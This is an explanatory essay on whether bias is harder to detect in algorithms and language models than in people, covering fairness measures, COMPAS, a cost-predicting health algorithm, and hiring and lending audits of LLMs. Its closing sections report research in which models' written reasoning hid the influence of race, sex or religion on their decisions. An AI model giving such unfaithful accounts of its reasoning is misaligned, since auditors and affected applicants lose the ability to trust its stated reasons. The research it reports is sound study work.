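In an invented example, a firm has 480 jobs and 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. It hires 300 of the men (30 per cent) and 180 of the women (18 per cent), a gap of 12 percentage points. The formula uses average scores, but the same subtraction works for hiring rates if one fills the 480 jobs four times, each time from a different ranking of the applicants.

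| Applicants ranked by | Men hired | Women hired | Gap in points | Points added, and their source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True productivity | 250 | 230 | 2 | 2, outside differences |
| First-year sales, the outcome the firm chose | 275 | 205 | 7 | 5, outcome |
| Ideal prediction of those sales from the firm's inputs | 280 | 200 | 8 | 1, inputs |
| The firm's actual screener | 300 | 180 | 12 | 4, training procedure |

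This firm would narrow the gap most by choosing another outcome, while collecting more facts about applicants would help little. A better set of inputs can shrink a gap, which would appear as a negative entry in the last column. The table doesn't show which of the 12 points are unlawful, because that depends on the legal rule and the firm's reasons.

A real investigator could not fill in the whole table, because nobody knows the applicants' true productivity or can observe the first-year sales of people the firm turned away. But she can replace one choice at a time, retrain the model, and measure how far the gap moves. If using two-year sales gives a gap of 8 points instead of 12, she has learned that the choice of outcome matters, even though she cannot say how much of the remaining 8 would exist in a perfectly fair process. She can also estimate how each change would affect the firm's productivity.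 Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of two algorithms, one of which selects a workforce that is 1 per cent more productive but includes 10 per cent fewer members of minorities. A judge still has to decide whether the extra productivity justifies the difference, but can do so knowing the size of the trade-off.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Researchers have used this approach on a real system. US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The researchers had records from a large academic hospital for 6,079 Black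 and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015, including the algorithm's inputs, its scores, and the patients' later health and medical costs.

The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score.

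Because Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the algorithm predicted, they could find the cause of the bias. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, assuming that sicker people cost more. It predicted cost about equally well for both races. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 and White patients' $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting it. The algorithm therefore underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs accurately. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7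 to 46.5 per cent.

As Kleinberg and colleagues recommend, the researchers then changed the outcome being predicted, training new predictors in the same way on the same hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the outcome was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Chicago Booth, the business school where one of the researchers worked, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias on data from more than 3.5 million patients. According to the school, the manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86 per cent on one measure.

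Comparing selection rates alone would have missed the bias. Black patients accounted for about 12 per cent of the records but 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold, so the algorithm appeared to favour them. The bias became visible only when the researchers compared patients' scores with how ill they were.

The study also allows a limited comparison with people, because doctors helped decide who joined the programme. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Enrolling patients at random from among those with similar scores would have produced a figure of 18.3 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, if any. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the algorithm's bias to one design decision, but they could not explain the doctors' choices, because enrolment also depended on human and administrative factors missing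 from the data.

The case is strong evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that it usually will. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access as unusual. Companies normally keep such algorithms to themselves, and outside researchers can document a disparity but not explain it. This algorithm was already affecting millions of patients when the study appeared.

### Judging results instead of code

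In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale warned that secret algorithms would make discrimination harder to uncover. Chander (2017) reviewed the book in *The Racist Algorithm?* and replied that opening up the code is the wrong remedy. In Chander's view, algorithms discriminate mostly because they learn from and operate on data from an unequal world. The code itself may be neutral, and publishing neutral code gives a company a good defence. Publication may also help people game the system.

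Chander proposes disclosing an algorithm's inputs and results, then checking whether a group does worse than others with the same relevant characteristics. This follows the example of Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, which found bias among employers without examining how they thought. Chander calls the human mind "the ultimate black box". On this view, researchers have always had to judge human decisions by their results, and they lose nothing by judging algorithms the same way.

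Another case that Chander discusses shows what an investigator can and cannot learn from results alone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found, without access to the code, that online searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrest records. An advertiser might have set this up deliberately, or the system might have learned that people clicked on such advertisements more often when the name sounded Black. Pasquale noted that outsiders could not easily tell which without the code and data. The results were enough to show that something needed fixing, which is Chander's main concern, but not to prove that someone intended it.

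Chander also thought a hiring program was less likely than a recruiter to react to names like Lakisha and Jamal. He reasoned that programmers have to write out their instructions step by step and colleagues review the code, and he found it hard to imagine anyone teaching a program to guess race from a name. This part of the argument is weaker now, because a language model learns associations with names from its training text without any programmer deciding that it should. The reference letters for Kelly and Joseph are an example.

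### Stored data and open access

Kleinberg and colleagues say their claim holds only if companies store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it available for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Their method suits systems in which the trainer, the screener and the data stay fixed. Search engines and online advertising systems retrain constantly as new data arrive, and the companies that run them may not keep enough records to reconstruct the system as it was on a given day. A law could require them to. Kleinberg and colleagues admit that this could be expensive, but point out that after the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act made firms keep a record of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market.

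Access is a separate obstacle. Public agencies often lack the staff to build their own algorithms, so they buy them. Like employers that rent a model, they may not have the details a court would want. Large AI models make both conditions harder to meet, and it is unclear how much of such a model an outsider could usefully inspect.

Kleinberg and colleagues were still calling for such rules in 2019. Wachter and colleagues describe what an applicant faces without those rules, so both groups could be right about the same algorithm.

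### When other features reveal the protected one

A more fundamental objection is that an investigator may have full access to the inputs and still learn little from them. US fair lending law has traditionally focused on what information a lender uses. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, argues that this approach fails when lenders use machine learning to set prices. A lender with enough other data about a borrower can infer the borrower's race without asking. In one study that Chander cites, the pages Facebook users had liked were enough to tell Black users from White users in 95 per cent of cases, and men from women in 93 per cent.

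Banning proxies as well as race does not solve the problem, because so many features correlate with race that it is unclear which ones count as proxies. Regulators could restrict lenders to a short list of approved inputs. Gillis objects that the predictions would then be much less accurate, and that the law could shut out the borrowers whom better predictions would help.

Gillis illustrates the argument with a hypothetical lender. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (2023), a set of slides on the same work, the lender learns from 2,000 past customers and sets prices for 2,000 new ones. The applications are real ones from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, but the defaults are simulated using a model of which applications lenders had rejected. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how large the disparities would be at a real lender, but better evidence that ordinary mortgage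 data can reveal a borrower's race, since that depends on the real applications.

The objection most weakens the test in which an investigator changes one feature. Suppose she changes a borrower's recorded race from Black to White and leaves the postcode, school and shopping history alone. If the loan's price stays the same, the lender appears not to discriminate, but the remaining features may still act as proxies for race. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that an algorithm with no access to race may use a proxy for it. They add that when several features overlap, the trainer keeps whichever are most useful for prediction, so a feature's presence in the screener does not show that it matters in itself.

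They also agree with Gillis that removing a protected characteristic can make matters worse. If managers rate salesmen fairly but give every saleswoman the lowest mark, an algorithm without data on sex will treat the ratings as accurate and underestimate all the women. An algorithm with that data can learn to ignore the ratings for women. Kleinberg and colleagues found a similar effect when they simulated college admissions using the records of 4,743 American students. Holding the share of admitted students who later got low grades at 14 per cent, a college could admit a class that was 7 per cent Black using predictions that left out race, or 19 per cent Black using predictions that included it. An inspector who only checked whether race was among the inputs would approve the first algorithm and reject the second, and American courts might well do the same.

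The best reply is that investigators can test an algorithm's outcomes as well as its inputs. Gillis proposes that regulators check whether a lender's algorithm gives similar prices to borrowers in similar situations, and how disparities change when a new method replaces an old one. The health algorithm shows why this is better than checking inputs. It left out race, so it would have passed an inspection of its inputs, but Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' health. Gillis is therefore right that regulators cannot clear an algorithm by inspecting its inputs alone, but the broader case for algorithms remains largely intact. A regulator can run a lender's algorithm on thousands of borrowers before the lender makes a single loan, and cannot do that with a loan officer.

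To test outcomes for bias, testers need a record of the borrowers' race and must decide which borrowers are in similar situations. Two people with the same income and debts may live in neighbourhoods where house prices move very differently, and rerunning the algorithm will not show whether they should pay the same.

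## The case that the real gap is an agreed standard of comparison

Suppose a lender hands over its model, the data behind it, and a record of every applicant's race and sex. An investigator can then work out exactly how each group fared. But to say whether the lender is biased, she also needs a standard of comparison, and people disagree about what it should be. Nachbar (2021), a law professor, partly blames this disagreement in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* for how little the large literature on unfair algorithms has achieved. Nachbar also doubts that more transparency is the answer, because people's decisions were never very transparent and discrimination law instead held people accountable for them. If Nachbar is right, better access to models will produce more evidence but not agreement on what it means.

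### Three measures of equal treatment

Statisticians have proposed many measures of fair treatment, but most of the argument is about three. Suppose a lender refuses every applicant it expects to default, and we compare two groups of applicants, A and B. In the formulas below, P(x | y) is the share of people in y who are also in x.

The simplest measure is equal selection rates, which means that the lender refuses the same share of each group:

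P(refused | A) = P(refused | B)

The impact ratio compares selection rates. It takes no account of who would have repaid.

Equal error rates do take account of it. The lender can refuse people who would have repaid, and it can approve people who go on to default. The share of good payers it refuses is the false positive rate (FPR), where "positive" means a prediction of default. The share of defaulters it approves is the false negative rate (FNR). Both have to match across the groups:

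P(refused | would repay, A) = P(refused | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

Equal predictive value concerns how often a refusal is correct. The share of refused applicants who would have defaulted is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it should not depend on the group:

P(would default | refused, A) = P(would default | refused, B)

Each of these measures matches somebody's idea of fairness. A woman who has always paid her debts will care about the false positive rate, because it is her chance of a mistaken refusal. A regulator might care more about predictive value, because if refusals are correct 80 per cent of the time for men and 60 per cent for women, the lender seems to be turning women down on weaker grounds.

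### Why the measures conflict

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups are usually incompatible. The paper is about criminal courts, but the same algebra applies to lending.

Call the share of a group that would default its base rate, p. The defaulters whom the lender refuses make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and the good payers whom it refuses make up (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, mistaken refusals and correct ones stand in the ratio (1 − PPV) to PPV. Therefore

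(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing both sides by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first factor on the right differs, so the false positive rates have to differ too. Say that PPV is 0.7 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, and that half of group A would default but only 30 per cent of group B:

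| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 350 | 210 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

The lender's refusals are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of defaulters in each. But a good payer in group A is more than twice as likely to be refused as one in group B. The lender also falls short on selection rates, because it approves 50 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, an impact ratio of 0.71.

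If the lender changes its rules to refuse 20 per cent of good payers and 70 per cent of defaulters in each group, the error rates will match. But refusals will be correct 78 per cent of the time in group A and only 60 per cent in group B, which gives group B a complaint it did not have before.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. They call a score calibrated if it matches the actual default rate in each group, so that about 30 per cent of the people in either group with a score of 30 per cent default. Two other desirable conditions are that good payers have the same average score in both groups, and that defaulters do too. A calibrated score can meet both of these conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. Even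 meeting all three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions.

Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict but does not end it. If PPV rises to 0.9 and FNR falls to 0.1 in the lending example, the false positive rates drop to 10 per cent and about 4 per cent, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 17 percentage points to 6.

### The COMPAS dispute

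Chouldechova was trying to make sense of an argument about COMPAS, a tool that many American courts used and that was built to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to be rated high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, Black defendants were about half as likely to be rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races.

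Both claims were right. Chouldechova checked them on ProPublica's published data, which covered 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants from Broward County, Florida. Over two years, 51 per cent of the Black defendants and 39 per cent of the White ones were recorded as reoffending. When base rates differ that much, a tool with equal predictive value for both groups can't have equal error rates. Some critics objected that ProPublica had counted any score above 4 out of 10 as high risk, but a large gap remained with the threshold at 7. Differences in the defendants' age, sex, criminal record and type of charge didn't fully explain the gap either. After adjusting for these, Chouldechova found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were still 1.72 times higher for Black defendants than for White ones.

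COMPAS could have lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for White defendants and kept predictive value equal for both groups, but only by missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova thought it might sometimes be better to give up equal predictive value, for instance by using a different threshold for each race. That would make the error rates easier to equalise, but the same score would have different consequences for Black and White defendants.

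The case supports the view that the standard is the real gap, since more data would not have ended the argument. But the disparity wasn't hard for journalists to find, and the company disputed what it meant. The choice between measures is also less arbitrary once the purpose of the rating is stated. If a high-risk rating leads to jail, it most harms people who would not have reoffended, which is a reason to care about false positives. Some risk scores are instead used to decide who gets extra support after prison, and a mistaken high rating then does much less harm.

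The lack of an agreed standard does suit whoever runs the system. EU law deliberately sets no fixed measure or threshold, and Wachter and colleagues warn that this could let would-be discriminators design systems and tests around the measures that favour them most.

### Outcomes that are wrong or missing

Calculating error rates and predictive value requires knowing who really defaulted or reoffended. Courts want to predict new crimes, but the COMPAS data include only the crimes that came to official notice. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Some defendants who appear in the data as law-abiding had probably just not been caught.

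The analysis can go wrong if police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another. If half the defendants in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80 per cent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 per cent in the other, the records will show base rates of 40 and 30 per cent. An auditor would conclude that the groups differ and that some conflict between the measures is unavoidable, even though the recorded difference comes entirely from policing.

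False arrests distort the records in a different way. Kleinberg and colleagues, in their work on discrimination and algorithms, imagine a city where Black and White residents commit crimes at the same rate and police arrest every offender, but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. Black residents are then arrested at twice the rate of White residents. An algorithm could predict future arrests in that city perfectly and still be badly wrong about crime.

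A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In the table above, it would see 150 defaults among the 500 people it approved in group A and 90 among the 700 it approved in group B, but it could not fill in either of the rows on refused applicants. Without those rows, it can't calculate the false positive rate, the false negative rate or the predictive value. That leaves only selection rates, which ignore who would have repaid.

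Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem and say it has had little systematic study. They expect a solution to draw on natural experiments, a method from social science. For example, if a bank happens to assign applications at random to strict and lenient loan officers, the extra borrowers approved by the lenient officers show how well some of the applicants refused by the strict officers would have repaid. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of the health algorithm because the hospital had health records for patients with low scores as well as high ones. Few employers have comparable records for the applicants they rejected.

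People can have all of these faults too. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who learned from the same skewed data would probably form the same mistaken impressions. For example, a recruiter who has hired few women has had few chances to see women succeed.

### When the output is text

A loan decision has a right answer in principle, because the borrower either repays or doesn't. But large AI models also draft e-mails, summarise files and write references, and no later event reveals what an unbiased reference would have contained. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) examines several established definitions of fairness and argues that each either does not extend to general-purpose language models (LLMs) or is unworkable in practice.

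One definition of fairness is unawareness, meaning that the decision-maker doesn't know the protected characteristic. Language models learn from text that is full of such information, and they can often guess personal characteristics from what someone has written online. Deleting this information would garble the training text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without the word "Portugal", a reader can no longer guess that she went to Brazil and spoke the language.

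Equal error rates and equal predictive value require a definite population, such as the defendants in one county. A language model has no such population, because people use it in many countries and for many purposes, and a model that treats groups equally in one place may not do so in another. A third definition, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person would have received the same output if she had belonged to a different group. To apply it, one has to know what else about her life would have been different, which can't be learned by changing the name on her application.

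The right standard also varies with the task. A lender may want a model that ignores sex, while a doctor needs one that considers whether the patient is pregnant. For pictures of chief executives, a tester could demand equal numbers of men and women or the proportions found among real chief executives where the user lives. When one model's output feeds into another, as when a chatbot writes the instructions for an image generator, the combined system may fail a standard that each model meets on its own.

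The word "impossibility" is stronger than the argument supports. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new definition might avoid the difficulties. They also favour testing models in particular settings. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) makes a similar point, describing bias as a normative concept and noting that tests have to fit the use and the people affected. An employer that uses a language model to screen applicants for one job has a definite population and decision. The three measures apply there again, and so does the problem of missing outcomes.

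Many testers of language models avoid these questions by adopting the simple rule that changing the group should not change the answer. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions for bias in language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring group differences. They argue that the rule is often wrong. For example, it would favour a model that wrongly says women are as liable as men to the US military draft. Google's chatbot Gemini applied diversity without regard to context when it generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

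Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. In one question, a clothing shop bans headwear, and the model must say which item the shop could stop a job applicant from wearing. The answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored 0.95 or more on popular older tests but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. Telling models to avoid bias usually made them worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

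Newer models still have the problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on the four of the eight sets that depend more on values than facts. On questions where the groups called for different answers, the model chose the expected one between 17 and 77 per cent of the time, depending on the set. The researchers suspected that models fall back on equal treatment because it is easier, so they made the model decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This raised its scores to between 42 and 90 per cent. Part of this gain may be spurious, because on the set about occupations the model decided that group membership mattered in 97 per cent of cases, when the correct figure was half.

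The people who wrote the questions decided which answers count as "correct". In one set, the correct answer is that a joke about Africans is more harmful than the same joke about Europeans. In another, it is that there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts, but not White ones. Plenty of people would reject one or both answers. Wang and colleagues accept this, and suggest that users choose the sets whose values they share. They also note that American law has been moving towards ignoring group differences. The test was meant to correct a crude standard, but the more careful standard it uses is no more widely agreed on.

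The disagreement matters less for ordinary hiring. Employment law requires that two applications differing only in the applicant's race get the same reply, with some exceptions, such as a synagogue choosing a director. A tester who gets different replies has found bias without settling what fairness means in general.

### An ideal decision, a person or another model

Even with an agreed measure, a tester has to decide what result is good enough. In the 2022 résumé experiment by Kline and colleagues, large employers contacted applicants with Black-sounding names 0.92 times as often as those with White-sounding names. A language model that screened the same applications with a ratio of 0.96 would be biased compared with an ideal decision-maker, whose ratio would be 1, but its gap would be half that of the recruiters it replaced. If the employer could have rented a different model with a ratio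 of 0.99 at the same price, the first model would look like a poor choice.

The ideal decision is the obvious standard of comparison when people know what it is. They know it in a paired test, but for most real applicants nobody can say who should have got the job.

Using human decisions as the standard is more practical, and it suits an employer deciding whether to automate. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) does this in part, comparing the sentences that language models propose with those that human judges imposed. A model that copied the judges exactly would score perfectly on this comparison while reproducing any bias they had. The study separately checks whether a model's sentences shift systematically with particular characteristics, which helps detect such bias.

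Comparing a model with people also requires data on people. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) found that a language model discriminated little against minority groups on average, but gave signs of a candidate's productivity different weight for different combinations of groups. They explain how to run a comparable experiment on human recruiters. Until someone runs it, it is unclear whether the model weighs these signs more evenly than recruiters do.

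The choice of standard can change who appears to be the victim. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) covers 29 language models, which on the whole favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. It traces these effects to alignment, the later stage of training in which developers shape how a model behaves. By the ideal standard, the models are biased against men and White candidates as well as disabled ones. The racial effect is the reverse of what decades of experiments on human employers have found, so someone whose main concern is the exclusion of Black applicants might consider the models an improvement, though a White applicant who lost a job to this bias would not.

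Comparing a model with other available models avoids some of these difficulties because it requires no theory of the ideal decision. Kleinberg and colleagues propose something similar for purpose-built predictors. An investigator could compare the information a firm collects about applicants with what other firms in the industry collect, since not all firms discriminate. A firm that differs greatly from the rest would need to explain why. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that the results can be counterintuitive. A firm that stops asking about criminal records may look more generous than its rivals but hire fewer Black applicants, because managers without that information may use race to guess who has a record.

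This standard fails if the alternatives have the same bias. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that language models have correlated biases in hiring, which make some groups more likely than others to be rejected by all of them. If every model on the market marks down the same applicants, comparing the models won't reveal the bias. Human recruiters from the same society can also share prejudices, but they haven't all learned from the same training data.

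### The same conflict in human decisions

The conflict between measures affects human decisions as well as automated ones. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan state that their theorem applies equally to risk scores from an algorithm and from a system of human decision-makers. If two groups of defendants reoffend at different rates, and a judge's predictions of who will reoffend are equally reliable for both, the judge's error rates will differ between the groups. The lack of an agreed standard therefore cannot by itself make bias harder to detect in AI than in people.

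The lack of an agreed standard may even be easier to deal with in an algorithm. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people using an algorithm have to state a trade-off and can also measure it. A university that wants both high grades and a racially diverse class can rank Black and White applicants on separate lists by their predicted grades. It can then vary how far down each list it goes and calculate how much the average grade would fall, if at all, for any given share of Black students. (American universities can no longer lawfully admit students this way, but the calculation is still possible.) An admissions committee that weighs the same two goals by discussion never learns how its choice affects the average grade.

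Sometimes the curve shows a smaller trade-off than people feared. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on bail in New York that found an algorithm could in principle let the city jail 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime, because it was better at identifying high-risk defendants. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of the city's jail inmates, would have benefited most.

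This reply is persuasive for a purpose-built predictor with a sound record of outcomes. If the record is faulty, the curve will be wrong, however precise it is. The reply is also less helpful for language models. An employer that asks one whether to interview an applicant and gets a yes or a no has no curve to examine. It could ask for a score out of 100 and try different thresholds, but the model was not built to predict any particular outcome, so the employer would still need data on how people with each score performed. For a reference letter or a summary of a medical file, there is no generally accepted quantity to plot.

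People can accept all of this arithmetic and still disagree about whose bias is harder to detect, because the three views also differ on four practical questions. How much of a large model can anyone usefully inspect? Do matched test applications work at least as well on models as on employers? Does a test result, whether or not it shows bias, hold when the model makes real decisions? What will courts and regulators accept as proof?

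## How much of a large model can be inspected

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a woman suing a property firm over its hiring algorithm. Her experts can examine the records the algorithm learned from, the outcome it predicts, and the facts it uses about each applicant, and they are allowed to run it again. If the firm had instead rented a language model and told it to pick the best salespeople, the experts would still have the applications and could still run the model on altered copies of them. But the developer would probably withhold most of its training data, and nobody would have chosen an outcome for the model to predict.

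### Training data

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says its models learn from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It describes the sources only broadly, as public data, data from partner companies, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI published the summary because a California law required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data by January 2026. The law, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets. According to Mondaq, Anthropic and Google also met the deadline, xAI sued the state instead, and the law sets no specific penalty for ignoring it. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared the OpenAI and Anthropic documents and found that neither names a specific dataset.

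The EU now requires a public summary too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September and covers that model and all its later releases. If a later release began to treat applicants differently, an auditor could not use the summary to find out what had changed in the data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. Twenty of the questions concern data, including the five largest sources of each kind and whether any outsider has direct access to it. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was one of the topics on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the questions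 and changed the list of companies. Some companies did, however, stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. The scores are also a year old, and the models covered include o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

The index measures what companies tell the public. A court could order them to hand over more, but it is less clear how an investigator would use it. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the health algorithm's bias to the cost column in its data, but the trillions of tokens in a large model's training text have no such column. An investigator could count how often the text links women's names with family life, but the count would not show which passages, if any, led the model to reject a particular woman.

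Some biases may not come from the data in any simple way. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, cite research in which models preferred text written by other models to text written by people, and research in which models developed biases towards newly invented groups. They still want developers to disclose data sources to help trace biases to their origins, and they also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Researchers could use these to test whether a bias was already present after the model was first trained on text or appeared only when the developer adjusted its behaviour.

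### Instructions in place of an objective

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text, then adjust it, often using people's ratings of its answers. Neither stage uses sales figures or loan defaults as a target, so the experts would have no such target to replace. Retraining a language model would also be far too expensive for a lawsuit.

The operator's instructions, which describe the job being filled and what to look for, are the closest thing a large model has to a predictor's chosen objective. They are easier to inspect in one respect, because they are in plain language. A judge can see that an employer asked for "energetic recent graduates", but not how that wording affects the model's decisions.

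*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows how unpredictable the effect can be. The researchers gave language models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every set of instructions included one of four warnings against bias. With short, simple instructions, the warnings worked, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

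With Meta as the employer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. Mistral Small 24B, a smaller model that anyone can download, went from 2 points to 11. In every case where a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's careers page talks about wanting people from all backgrounds, which looks like an obvious explanation, but the gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted those phrases. Telling the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. Adding that the company would accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought it back. (For that last test the researchers used an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.)

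Nobody could have worked this out by reading the instructions, which contain a warning against discrimination, a description of the company and a demand for high standards. A judge would find nothing objectionable in them. An investigator therefore has to run the model with the operator's exact instructions and settings, because an audit that uses shortened instructions may miss bias that appears in actual use. An employer that wrote the instructions can supply them, but one that bought a finished screening product may have to ask the vendor. A rejected applicant has no way to get them without a legal claim.

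Rerunning a decision also requires the same model. Developers update and retire models, and a firm that rents its model can't keep a copy, so the one that rejected an applicant in March may no longer be available when her case reaches court. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to keep old models so that researchers can trace behaviour across model generations.

### When the explanation leaves out the cause

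Unlike purpose-built predictors, many large models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an operator can save it. If this reasoning were accurate, it would be a better record than recruiters usually leave, and much of the missing information about data and objectives would matter less.

Karvonen and Marks used keyword searches and GPT-4o to look for signs of bias in the stated reasoning of models whose decisions were clearly biased. They found no case in which a model gave race or sex as a factor. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when only the candidate's race or sex changed. The model did not acknowledge the influence of race or sex in any of its explanations.

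Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2022, Wei and others described how asking models to reason step by step improves their answers. A year later, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin and colleagues, described unfaithful explanations in this kind of reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks knew which biases they were looking for, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a system that looks for biases nobody has thought of in advance. They count a feature of an application as an "unverbalized bias" if changing it shifts the model's decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flips.

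The first condition depends only on the flips. Say that a tester submits 1,000 loan applications in two versions, with and without the feature. The model approves 70 of them only with the feature and 30 only without it, and makes the same decision on both versions of the other 900. The effect is then

(70 − 30) ÷ 1,000 = 0.04

or 4 percentage points. If the feature made no difference, the 100 flips should have split about evenly.

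Arcuschin and colleagues chose the features by showing a language model 30 applications from each task, without the decisions, and asking it what might influence someone judging them. A second model wrote the paired versions, and a third checked whether the stated reasoning mentioned the feature. Because the system tests dozens of features at once, a few would look significant by chance, so the researchers required much stronger evidence for each one than they would for a single test.

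They ran the system on seven models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3) and three tasks. The job applications were real résumés, while the loan and university applications were synthetic. The table shows in how many of the seven models they found each kind of unverbalized bias.

| Task | Applications | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities | Other biases |
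|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 1,336 | 5 | 5 | Spanish speakers (1) |
| Loans | 2,500 | 5 | 2 | Fluent English (3), formal tone (2), minority religions (1) |
| University admission | 1,500 | 3 | 4 | None |

No gender bias favoured men, and no racial bias favoured the majority. The effects averaged 3.4 points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed a religious bias when judging 2,500 loan applications. The two versions of each application differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair, the model rejected the first applicant on the grounds that the debts were too high for the income, and approved the second on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts.

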